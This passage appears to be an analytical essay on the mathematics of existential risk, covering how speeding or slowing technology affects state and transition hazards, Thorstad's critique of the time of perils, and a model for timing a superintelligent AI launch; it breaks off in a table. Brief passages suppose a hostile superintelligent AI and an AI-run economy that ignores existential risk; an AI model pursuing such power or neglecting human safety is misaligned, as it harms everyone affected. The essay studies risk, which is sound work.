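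So far, acceleration has meant that everything relevant to the danger moves faster at once, including vaccines and treaties as well as weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. The hazard rate at time t is the level of technology, A, multiplied by x, which stands for policies and tools that make the world safer. These improve with the calendar and not with technology:

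hazard rate = A × x, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(-2)

Technology raises the hazard and the protections lower it, so the outcome depends on which moves faster. For any k below 1, the total hazard over the whole future is 1/(1 - k). If technology stands still (k = 0), the total is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. The chance of survival falls to 14 percent when k is 0.5 and the total is 2, and to about 1 in 22,000 when k is 0.9 and the total is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

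The identity does not apply here because the danger of a given level of technology depends on the date. A faster world reaches each level earlier, when the protections are weaker. Whether the counterexample describes the real world depends on what produces safety. New vaccines and better sensors probably arrive sooner if research in general speeds up. But a legislature that takes four years to pass a law will still take four years, and rival states may still need a generation to learn to trust each other. The more of the world's protection comes from slow processes like these, the weaker the case for general acceleration.

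It may be possible to speed up some technologies and hold back others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than any change in the overall pace. Their result about acceleration does not count against this, because it concerns only the speed of movement along a fixed path.

Changing the pace of one technology can also change the order of the transitions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that the largest risks other than AI come from the arrival of technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and that a superintelligent AI that shared human goals could protect the world from them. If so, delaying AI means facing more of these transitions without that protection.

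For example, suppose the arrival of AI carries a 10 percent risk, and another technology carries a 3 percent risk that a successful AI would remove. The chance of surviving both is 87.3 percent if the other technology comes first and 90 percent if AI does. Speeding up both by the same factor doesn't change their order and gains nothing, so this supports speeding up AI relative to other technologies, not faster progress in general. It also assumes that AI would be no more dangerous if it arrived earlier, which many people who work on AI safety would dispute.

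### When development itself is dangerous

The accounting identity makes transition hazard proportional to speed. To relax this assumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the speed to a power, which they call zeta (ζ). In the notation used here, the transition hazard becomes k(F) × v^ζ per year. Dividing by v gives the hazard per unit of capability, so the transition term in the identity becomes:

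∫ k(F) × v^(ζ - 1) dF

Faster progress lowers the total transition hazard if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. If ζ is exactly 1, speed has no effect and the original identity holds. Doubling the speed multiplies the total hazard by 0.71 when ζ is 0.5 and by 2 when ζ is 2.

The value of ζ depends on whether it is more dangerous to run risky experiments together or one after another. Suppose a laboratory building can leak a pathogen on any day it is open, however many projects it houses. Running two projects side by side halves the time the building has to stay open. If each project also adds some danger of its own, doubling the pace raises the daily hazard by less than a factor of two, so ζ is between 0 and 1. When ζ is 0, the pace has no effect on the daily hazard, and the risk is pure state risk.

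A ζ of 1 fits unrelated experiments. If two laboratories on different continents test unrelated pathogens, the chance that at least one test causes a disaster is the same whether the tests happen in the same month or ten years apart.

A ζ above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when they overlap. The specialists who would contain an accident at one laboratory may already be dealing with an accident at another, or two new technologies may be dangerous in combination before anyone has adapted to either. This is also how the model can represent haste. (A modeller who sets ζ above 1 because hurried developers have less time for safety research, and then adds safety knowledge as a separate quantity, has counted the same effect twice.)

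Using a single value of ζ at every speed is a simplifying assumption. Doubling the pace of progress might do no harm if progress is slow, but a great deal if regulators and laboratories are already strained.

#### The Russian roulette model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's 2016 model of risky experiments has a ζ of 1. Each experiment is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and the total risk depends on the number of pulls. If the player spins the cylinder of a six-shooter before each pull, the chance of surviving five pulls is 40 percent, whether they take five minutes or five years.

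In this model, each proportional increase in technology carries the same risk. Suppose every doubling has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If technology grows 2 percent a year, a doubling takes about 35 years and the hazard rate is about 0.15 percent a year. At 4 percent growth, a doubling takes about 17 years and the hazard rate is about 0.3 percent a year. Faster growth doubles the yearly risk, but the chance of surviving each doubling is still 95 percent.

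Other versions of the model make later developments more or less dangerous than earlier ones. Technology has grown at a roughly constant proportional rate for a long time, so a faster pace cannot explain any rise in the hazard rate. If the hazard rate has risen, and the risk comes from development, then each new round of technology must be more dangerous than the last.

#### The safest speed

Faster progress can now lower state risk while raising transition risk. The table below uses the earlier climb from capability 0 to 1, with a state hazard of 1 percent a year. In each row, the transitions add 0.10 to the cumulative hazard if the climb takes ten years. The entries give the cumulative hazard, with the chance of completing the climb in brackets.

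| ζ | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.121 (88.6%) | 0.200 (81.9%) | 0.341 (71.1%) |
| 1 | 0.150 (86.1%) | 0.200 (81.9%) | 0.300 (74.1%) |
| 2 | 0.250 (77.9%) | 0.200 (81.9%) | 0.250 (77.9%) |

When ζ is 0.5 or 1, faster is always safer. When ζ is 2, a ten-year climb is safest. A faster climb raises transition hazard by more than it lowers state hazard, and a slower climb raises state hazard by more than it lowers transition hazard. A sudden leap, the best case when only state risk mattered, is now the worst, because transition hazard grows without limit as the climb time approaches zero.

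The December 2025 version of the paper is about this safest speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster technological progress makes people both richer and safer.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers on the new version, concludes that once any danger exists, slowing technological progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely. It also quotes the passage that limits this conclusion. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, although any state risk keeps it above zero.

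The safest speed can be above zero but still much slower than a world's current speed. Suppose ζ is 2 and the state hazard in the table is 0.01 percent a year instead of 1 percent. The safest climb then takes 100 years, and completing it in ten would cut the chance of success from 98.0 to 90.4 percent. A world on the ten-year path should slow down a great deal. Whether the real world should speed up or slow down depends on which side of the safest speed it is on, and working that out requires the size of the state hazard, the size of the transition hazard and the value of ζ.

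Gan's results for AI also rely on a ζ of 1. He notes that if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, a company could add risk by catching up quickly after a pause.

### Slowing down is different from stopping

Slowing progress delays a transition, while a permanent stop prevents it. In the accounting identity, the integrals run up to the highest level the world ever reaches. A permanent stop lowers that limit and removes all the transition hazard above it, but a change of speed leaves the limit unchanged.

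If transitions were the only danger, stopping at once would be safest for any ζ above zero. In the Russian roulette model, delaying the next transition doesn't reduce the total risk, but stopping permanently does. Jones finds that stopping can eventually be best, because if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, further technology is at some point no longer worth the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that in their more general model, this result disappears if the assumptions change slightly.

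With state risk, stopping is also risky, because the world keeps the hazard rate of the level where it stops. Suppose the world in the worked example has reached the middle level and can either stay there, with a risk of 0.5 percent a year, or go straight through a transition with a 10 percent risk to a level with a risk of 0.2 percent a year. After 20 years, its chance of survival is 90.5 percent if it stays and 86.5 percent if it goes on. The two chances are equal after about 35 years. After a century, the chance is 60.7 percent if it stays and 73.7 percent if it goes on.

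At the first level, however, where the hazard rate is only 0.2 percent a year, stopping is safer. A world that stops there has an 81.9 percent chance of lasting a century, compared with 70.4 percent if it goes on through both transitions. Going on also gives a lower chance of survival over any longer period, because the last level is no safer than the first. Stopping is a mistake in the long run only if some later level is safer than the present one and lasts long enough to offset the risk of getting there.

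Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a stronger result because they assume the hazard rate can eventually fall to almost nothing and they count the whole future. Any constant hazard rate, however low, ends in catastrophe if it continues forever, so a world that stops growing has no chance of permanent survival. But in their simulation, a world that keeps growing faces a total hazard of 0.43, and a stopped world would take about 430 years to accumulate that much at today's rate of 0.1 percent a year. For at least the next few decades, the stopped world would be safer, because the growing world's hazard rate has to rise before it can fall.

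A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's earlier work on the model, wrote that the case for speeding up progress is less clear if the world is still early on the curve, where the hazard is low, and the peak ahead is high enough.

Within the model, a world that is going to cross the peak anyway is better off crossing it quickly, and the higher the peak, the more it gains from speed, so this doubt fails as an objection to speed. It has more force as an argument for never crossing the peak. Suppose the hazard rate today is 0.01 percent a year, and the rest of the path adds a total hazard of 1 before the world is perfectly safe. Going on gives a 37 percent chance of surviving forever. A world that stopped would take 10,000 years to accumulate the same hazard, and many people would prefer those years to the 37 percent chance.

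Temporarily stopping technological progress only delays the transitions. If the world in the worked example halts at the middle level for ten extra years and then continues, it still faces the 10 percent transition, and its chance of survival drops from 81.5 to 77.5 percent. So anyone who wants to stop technology to avoid the transitions has to explain how the stop could last. If it can't last, they have to justify it by what people would do with the extra time.

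### How safety policy responds to speed

The calculations so far treat the danger at each level as fixed, but governments can reduce it at a cost. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two earlier models, by Jones in 2016 and Aschenbrenner in 2020, in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In Aschenbrenner's version, a larger economy faces a greater risk each year. Faster growth may still be worthwhile because society gets rich enough to shift decisively to safety at an earlier date, and so spends fewer years at risk.

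Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this idea by modeling a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or spending on pandemic detection. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a larger share of consumption.

When the risk is pure state risk, this strengthens the case for speed in two ways. People in the richer world that arrives sooner are also more careful. And if people expect faster growth in future, they value the future more, so the planner imposes stricter safety measures today. Neither effect contributes to the 0.7 points from the ten-year leap, because in that simulation the planner makes no sacrifices for about another 25 years. The whole gain comes from the skipped decade.

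The planner matters more when the risk is transition risk. Without any policy response, faster progress lowers total transition risk only if ζ is below 1. Under the best possible policy, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a brief acceleration lowers it whenever:

ζ < 1 + β/(γ - 1)

The parameter β measures how strongly the hazard responds to cuts in consumption. If β is 2, halving consumption at a given level of technology cuts the hazard to a quarter. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the formula assumes it is above 1. With the values in the paper's simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold for ζ is 5 instead of 1. If γ is 3, the threshold is 2.

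This is because a faster pace makes each month more dangerous, and the planner responds by giving up more consumption. Suppose ζ is 2 and the pace doubles. If the planner did not respond, the hazard rate would quadruple and a given stretch of progress would take half as long, so the total hazard over that stretch would double. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the planner's best response is to cut consumption to about 57 percent of what it would have been at that level of technology. The hazard rate then rises by only about a third. Since the stretch takes half as long, the total hazard over it falls by about a third.

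A 43 percent cut in consumption is enormous. No government has made a sacrifice on that scale to reduce existential risk, and one that did so because research was moving too fast would surely face pressure to slow the research instead. The wider threshold also applies only once the planner has started making sacrifices, which in the simulation is decades away. Until then, the threshold is still 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this late start an unappealing feature of their simple model and explain how to change it, so they are not predicting that governments will do nothing until then.

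They also warn that the model exaggerates one advantage of speed, because it treats a sacrifice as protection against every experiment under way at the time. This is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can give early warning of an outbreak from any number of laboratories at no extra cost, but wrong for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. If most safety measures are like protective equipment, doing two experiments at once saves little, and the true threshold is closer to 1.

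A deeper objection is that governments do not behave like the planner. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about an early draft, Carl Shulman argued that fear of being conquered or falling behind a competitor can drive a society to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich it becomes. Another commenter agreed and thought the model should probably not change anyone's beliefs much. In a 2024 paper, Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that the actual response to existential risk is far from the best one, even for a society that cares little about the distant future.

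Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite that paper and accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they think policy would have to fail badly and for a long time before a general slowdown reduced the total risk. That is plausible for state risk, but a milder failure is enough for transition risk. If ζ is above 1 and policy merely fails to react to speed, a slowdown reduces the transition hazard.

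Rivalry could lead to more risk than a fixed policy would. Competitors may relax their precautions when progress speeds up, whereas the planner tightens them. If doubling the pace led competitors to relax precautions enough that each experiment became a tenth more dangerous, the total transition hazard would rise by a tenth even with a ζ of 1.

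## What does the model say about the very long run?

After the last transition in the worked example, the hazard rate stays at 0.2 percent a year. This terminal rate is enough by itself to bring the chance of survival close to zero over a long enough period, because it halves that chance every 347 years. A world that has reached the last level has a 13.5 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years and about 1 chance in 485 million of lasting another 10,000.

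If the yearly hazard rate settles at a constant above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, because the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Lowering that constant only delays catastrophe. At one in a million a year, the chance of survival halves about every 693,000 years.

People who write about the long-term future often consider much longer periods. Thorstad discusses Bostrom's scenario in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. To have even 1 chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need a constant risk of at most about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low.) Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century is about 90,000 times higher.

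### Conditions for lasting survival

Lasting survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if the rate is proportional to t^(-κ), where t is time, the cumulative hazard is finite only when κ is above 1.

Each world in the table starts with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year. In the middle three rows, the rate after t years is 0.2 percent divided by (1 + t/100)^κ.

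| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13.5% | 1 in 485 million | practically 0 | 0 |
| κ = 1 | 61.9% | 39.7% | 15.8% | 0 |
| κ = 1.5 | 75.6% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| κ = 2 | 83.4% | 82.0% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Halves every century | 75.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When κ is 1, the hazard rate falls toward zero, but catastrophe is still certain. In the long run, every tenfold increase in elapsed time adds another 0.46 to the cumulative hazard, because the rate falls only as fast as the periods get longer. Each increase therefore eliminates 37 percent of the surviving worlds.

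No one could tell from experience which of these worlds they lived in. After a century, the hazard rate is 0.10 percent a year when κ is 1 and 0.07 percent when κ is 1.5. Despite these similar rates, the chance of lasting forever is zero in the first world and 67 percent in the second. Any claim about permanent survival therefore depends partly on an assumption about how the hazard behaves in a future too distant to observe.

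A similar condition applies to transitions. If there are infinitely many of them, the world has a nonzero chance of surviving them all only if their risks have a finite sum and none of them is certain to be fatal. If every transition carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of survival is 35 percent after ten transitions and 0.5 percent after fifty, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Suppose instead that the first transition carries a 10 percent risk and that the risk halves each time, to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The risks add up to 20 percent, and the world has about an 81 percent chance of surviving the endless series. Most of the danger comes early, since the first three transitions bring the chance of survival down to 83 percent.

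If the risk per transition falls too slowly, the chance of survival still tends to zero. This happens if the second transition is half as risky as the first, the third a third as risky, and so on, because the sum of these risks is infinite. The decline is very gradual, though. If the first transition carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of survival is still 23.5 percent after a million transitions.

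### How the horizon reverses a verdict

In the worked example, refusing the 10 percent transition and staying at 0.5 percent a year is safer for about 35 years and riskier after that. The break-even time comes from dividing the hazard of the transition by the yearly hazard it saves:

break-even time = -ln(1 - p) / (present rate - terminal rate)

The break-even time here is 0.105/0.003, or 35 years. It would be 105 years if the terminal rate were 0.4 percent, and 21 years if the terminal rate were zero. With a terminal rate of 0.5 percent or more, the transition would never break even. If the transition carried a 50 percent risk instead of 10 percent, the break-even time at the original terminal rate would be 231 years.

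Two people who accept every number in the model can therefore still disagree about the transition if one is looking 30 years ahead and the other 200 years.

Accepting the transition raises the chance of survival most at about 340 years, by 27 percentage points. The advantage then shrinks, because catastrophe becomes likely in both worlds. After 10,000 years, the world that accepted the transition is far more likely to have survived than the one that refused it, but its chance is only about 2 in a billion.

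Comparing expected years of survival avoids having to choose a date. At a constant hazard rate, expected survival is one divided by the rate. Staying gives an expected 200 years, while going on gives a 90 percent chance of reaching a level with an expected 500 years, for an overall expectation of 450 years.

The choice with the better odds of survival in the very long run can have fewer expected years. With a terminal rate of 0.48 percent, a world that goes on is more likely than one that stays to still exist at any date beyond about 527 years. But going on gives only 187.5 expected years, compared with 200 from staying, because the 10 percent of worlds lost at the start would have had many good years if they had stayed.

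Discounting the future also favors staying. A discount rate reduces the weight of each later year by a fixed proportion, so it enters the calculation just as an additional hazard rate would. In the original example, someone who discounts future years by more than 2.5 percent a year should refuse the transition. Conversely, Thorstad (2023) points out in *High risk, low reward* that if existential risk is high, the risk itself heavily discounts the distant future, so someone can give that future less weight without claiming that later lives matter less because they are later.

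### What cutting each risk is worth

If a world is about to go through a transition with risk p and then faces a constant terminal rate r, its expected future is (1 - p)/r years. With a 10 percent transition risk and a terminal rate of 0.2 percent a year, that is 450 years.

| Change | Expected future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard of the first year after the transition | 450.9 years | 0.9 years |
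| Halve the transition risk | 475 years | 25 years |
| Remove the transition risk completely | 500 years | 50 years |
| Halve the terminal rate | 900 years | 450 years |

Halving the terminal rate gains 18 times as many years as halving the transition risk, but it is a much larger undertaking because the lower rate has to last for as long as the world does. A safety measure that wears off is worth far less. To match the 25 years gained by halving the transition risk, a temporary measure would have to remove the whole yearly hazard for about 28 years, while a permanent one would only have to cut the terminal rate by about 5 percent.

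The value of a safer transition depends on the terminal rate, r, because each percentage point of transition risk shortens the expected future by 0.01/r years. That is 5 years at a terminal rate of 0.2 percent a year, and it would be 10,000 years at a rate of one in a million. Someone who wants to show that making a transition safer has enormous value therefore has to argue for a very low terminal rate, however dangerous the transition is.

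If the world has a chance of lasting forever, its expected future is infinite with or without the safety measure, so expected years can't be used to compare the two cases. The chance of lasting survival still allows a comparison. If the hazard after the transition followed the κ = 2 row of the first table, halving the transition risk would raise that chance from 73.7 to 77.8 percent.

### Thorstad's argument

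Many people believe that reducing existential risk even slightly is worth more than almost anything else. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives the usual reason, that the future could contain perhaps 10^52 people with very good lives. Many who hold this view also think the risk this century is high, around 20 percent. Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first.

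He starts from a model by Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the value of the whole future is:

V = v(1 - r) + v(1 - r)² + v(1 - r)³ + ... = v(1 - r)/r

With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose people now reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 - f)r. This raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r. A world that gets through it gains the value of the century itself, v, plus the value of the future from then on, v(1 - r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore:

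f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times the value of one century, however large the risk is. Halving a 20 percent risk saves 10 worlds in 100, each with an expected future worth five centuries. Halving a 2 percent risk saves only 1 world in 100, but its expected future is worth fifty centuries, so both reductions are worth half a century. Removing the century's risk completely is worth only one century, just as removing one year's hazard added about one year in the earlier calculation.

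Half a century of human life is a great deal, but far from astronomical. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the example of cutting this century's risk by one trillionth, which would be worth a trillionth of a century. Lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good than that reduction.

A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the starting risk is high. Lowering the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent is worth half a century.

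Thorstad then tries changing the model to recover the astronomical value of reducing risk. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only N centuries. If the risk starts at 20 percent per century, cutting it by 10 percent in every future century is worth 0.56 centuries, and even cutting it by 90 percent is worth only 45.

Later centuries might also be more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at a risk of 20 percent per century, but almost 50,000 times as much at 0.2 percent, because humanity is then much more likely to survive into the more valuable centuries.

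Exponential growth in value could outpace even a high risk and make total expected value infinite. Thorstad finds this implausible, pointing out that income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries if it kept growing at 2.1 percent a year.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that r is the same in every century. If later centuries are safer, the value of reaching them no longer shrinks in proportion to today's risk, and the cancellation fails.

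### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations discovering dangerous technologies and either learning to limit them or perishing. In a model of transitions, the hypothesis that humanity is in such a time means that only a few dangerous steps remain and that the terminal rate after them is very low.

Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing today's risk astronomically valuable. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and that the risk is then r_L per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

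f × v × [1 - (1 - r)^N] + f × r × (1 - r)^(N - 1) × v(1 - r_L)/r_L

The first term covers the dangerous period and cannot exceed the value of one century. The second term covers the safe period that follows. The next table shows the total for a 10 percent cut, with r at 20 percent, in units of one century's value.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
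| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it on each day of a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of reaching the long life that follows, so precautions are well worth taking. The second will almost certainly die during the year, whatever precautions they take on the first day.

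The worked example does not describe a time of perils in this sense. Its terminal rate of 0.2 percent a year is about 18 percent a century, nearly as high as the 20 percent that Thorstad's pessimist assigns to the present. The 20 percent risk would have to fall by a factor of 200 to reach even the middle row of the table.

Natural extinction risk suggests how low the terminal rate could go. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated upper limits on this risk from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they consider a higher rate almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10 percent. Applying the same 10 percent standard to the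 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives the stricter limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

This reasoning may suffer from survivorship bias, since only surviving species can ask how long they have survived. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, this bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if a species always needs close to 200,000 years before it can study its own past, which they find implausible. They add that the record offers no such reassurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war.

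If there were no man-made risk and natural risk were at the strictest ceiling, the terminal rate would be about 0.011 percent a century. This is close to the rate in the bottom row of the table, so the 160 centuries in that row's first cell depend on people making their own technologies almost perfectly safe within two centuries. At this terminal rate, halving a 10 percent transition risk would add about 43,500 years to the expected future, compared with 25 years in the earlier example.

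The real natural rate may be well below the ceiling, and technology could lower it further. But even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a rate about one-sixtieth of the strictest ceiling.

### Why would the risk fall?

Thorstad objects that people who believe in a time of perils have said little about what would end it. They think the risk is high today mainly because of new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. At first glance, this suggests that the risk will rise.

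One proposed answer is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that these would help far too little. If a nation with a twentieth of the world's population began to act for everyone, existential risk would matter to it at most twenty times as much, because it would be protecting twenty times as many people. But the hypothesis requires the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Governments could become more patient, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

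Another answer is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are only a tiny part of Ord's total. An engineered pathogen could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a hostile superintelligent AI could presumably follow them. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia, which is too late to keep the time of perils short.

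Thorstad explicitly leaves out a third answer, that AI will end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that humanity faces the risk from superintelligent AI only once. If such an AI is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, that danger is over. A benevolent one might also protect people from other dangers. Some models of AI takeoff similarly assume that the hazard ends when the takeoff is complete.

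This omission leaves a large gap in Thorstad's case, because many of the pessimists he is answering expect much of the danger to come from AI. But the single-trial argument assumes, without showing, that AI will either destroy humanity on arrival or never threaten it again. The argument fails if each new system, or each further year of operation, brings a new danger.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

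Economists have another reason to expect the risk to fall, based on what people choose to buy as they get richer. In an environmental Kuznets curve, pollution rises while a country is poor and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Aschenbrenner argued in an early draft that existential risk could follow the same pattern. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but raises several objections.

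In the draft, the hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. Thorstad objects that most pessimists blame technology, not consumption. A laboratory that can build a dangerous pathogen is just as dangerous in a country where people live modestly. Technology also feeds into both sectors of the economy, so he sees no reason to expect a result about consumption to apply to technology.

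He also doubts that devoting more resources to safety reliably reduces risk. Moving more workers into asteroid defence achieves little without the technology to deflect asteroids, and Ord himself thinks that developing this technology would be a bad idea, because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Finally, the draft assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but protection from extinction benefits every country, so each has an incentive to leave it to the others.

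Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge these criticisms in their 2024 paper and believe that their new model withstands them. In this model, the hazard rate depends directly on technology:

hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β

Here c is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, giving up the rest for safety. Better technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. This answers the objection that the argument applies only to dangers caused by consumption.

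At first, the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough for sacrifices to be worthwhile, x begins to fall.

Whether this produces lasting survival depends on γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The following results use the paper's simulation values for the other parameters.

| γ | Hazard rate in the distant future | Chance of lasting survival |
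|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 173 years | Above zero |
| 1 | Falls like 1/t | Zero |
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5 percent a year | Zero |

The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1 percent more against the extra chance of losing the future. If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same pace, so the planner tolerates the same hazard rate forever. If γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the planner tolerates a lower and lower hazard rate.

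So growing richer does not guarantee safety, even with a perfectly rational planner in charge. The authors cite several empirical studies to support a γ above 1, and with γ at 1.5 their simulation gives the 65 percent chance of survival from today.

That result depends on eventually spending nearly all of what the economy could produce on safety. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people keep falls by 1.2 percent a year, halving about every 58 years. After 500 years at this pace, it is about one four-hundredth of what it was. People's actual consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year because technology advances faster than this share falls.

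Present spending is far below this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about 100 million dollars on reducing existential risk in 2020, or around a millionth of its income. They consider this a large underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that people adopt mainly for other reasons. They also point out that no one spent anything three centuries ago, because the idea of humanity destroying itself barely existed. The rise since then supports the direction of the curve, but it is little evidence about whether the response will be large enough.

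The curve also requires technology to keep growing quickly. If technology grew as a power of time instead of by a constant percentage each year, the planner would get richer too slowly for the hazard to fall fast enough, unless the power were high enough. With the simulation's values, the power would have to be greater than five for lasting survival to be possible.

Thorstad's other two objections still apply. The new model assumes that β is greater than α, which means that a society can always make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if this were false, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. The asteroid example casts doubt on this assumption, and the paper does not measure whether it holds. The paper also still assumes an ideal planner.

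*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a much darker path, in which AI runs the economy and does nothing to limit existential risk. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount every year when consumption grows exponentially. If the rate started at zero and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, the chance of survival would be 61 percent after a century, 13.5 percent after two and about 1 percent after three. In another version, the rate rises towards a fixed limit, so catastrophe comes later but is still certain. In both versions, growth makes the world less safe because no one spends the new wealth on safety.

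In a forum thread started by Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Trammell wrote that others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers before Thorstad made it. But the case Trammell worked through in detail concerned asteroid monitoring and a different paper. On the time of perils, he said only that he had emailed Thorstad an objection and that Thorstad had been too busy to consider it.

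Another participant in the thread, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that a very large future population does not have to be likely, as long as it is not vanishingly unlikely. The same reasoning applies to a very low terminal rate. Suppose the transition carries a 10 percent risk, and the yearly risk afterward has a 5 percent chance of being one in a million and a 95 percent chance of being 0.2 percent. The expected future is then about 45,000 years, compared with 450 if the yearly risk were certain to be 0.2 percent, and 99 percent of it comes from the unlikely case. Even if Thorstad is right that the time of perils is poorly supported, a safer transition can still be worth a hundred times what the constant-risk model implies, unless he can also show that the chance of lasting safety is far below 5 percent.

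## When is it worth waiting for a safer transition?

If people use a delay for safety research, the next transition gets safer while they wait, but they also stay exposed to every other danger. At some point, another year of research reduces the transition risk by less than the risk people face from those other dangers during that year.

The simplest model of whether to wait has a single transition, the launch of a superintelligent AI. Bostrom credits this model to Binder (2021) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Until the launch, the world faces a constant background hazard from other causes. A failed launch means extinction, and a successful one permanently ends all danger. The only aim is to reach this safe state, so the model gives no weight to when the world reaches it or how people live until then.

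### Binder's rule

Let h be the background hazard rate and q(t) the chance that a launch at time t succeeds. The world has to survive until t and then launch successfully, so the overall chance of success is:

W(t) = e^(-ht) × q(t)

If q'(t) is the yearly rise in the chance of a successful launch, the slope of W is:

W'(t) = e^(-ht) × [q'(t) - h × q(t)]

The exponential is always positive, so waiting a little longer helps whenever the bracket is positive. Dividing by q(t) gives Binder's rule, which is to wait as long as:

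q'(t)/q(t) > h

The left side is the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success. If a year of research would raise that chance from 80 to 82 percent, the proportional gain is 2.5 percent, so it is worth waiting the year when the background risk is lower than that.

Now suppose that the transition risk p starts at p₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate b, so that p(t) = p₀e^(-bt). The chance of success is 1 - p, and it rises by b × p a year. The rule becomes:

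b × p > h × (1 - p)

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (b + h) > h. The world should therefore wait while the risk is above a threshold, and launch when it reaches:

p* = h/(b + h)

The time this takes is (1/b) × ln(p₀/p*).

If the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, a background rate of 0.1 percent a year gives a threshold of 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which the transition risk reaches after 30 years. A background rate of 1 percent a year gives a threshold of 0.01/0.11, or about 9 percent, which it reaches after about 8 years.

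| Launch after | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success, background 0.1% a year | Chance of success, background 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
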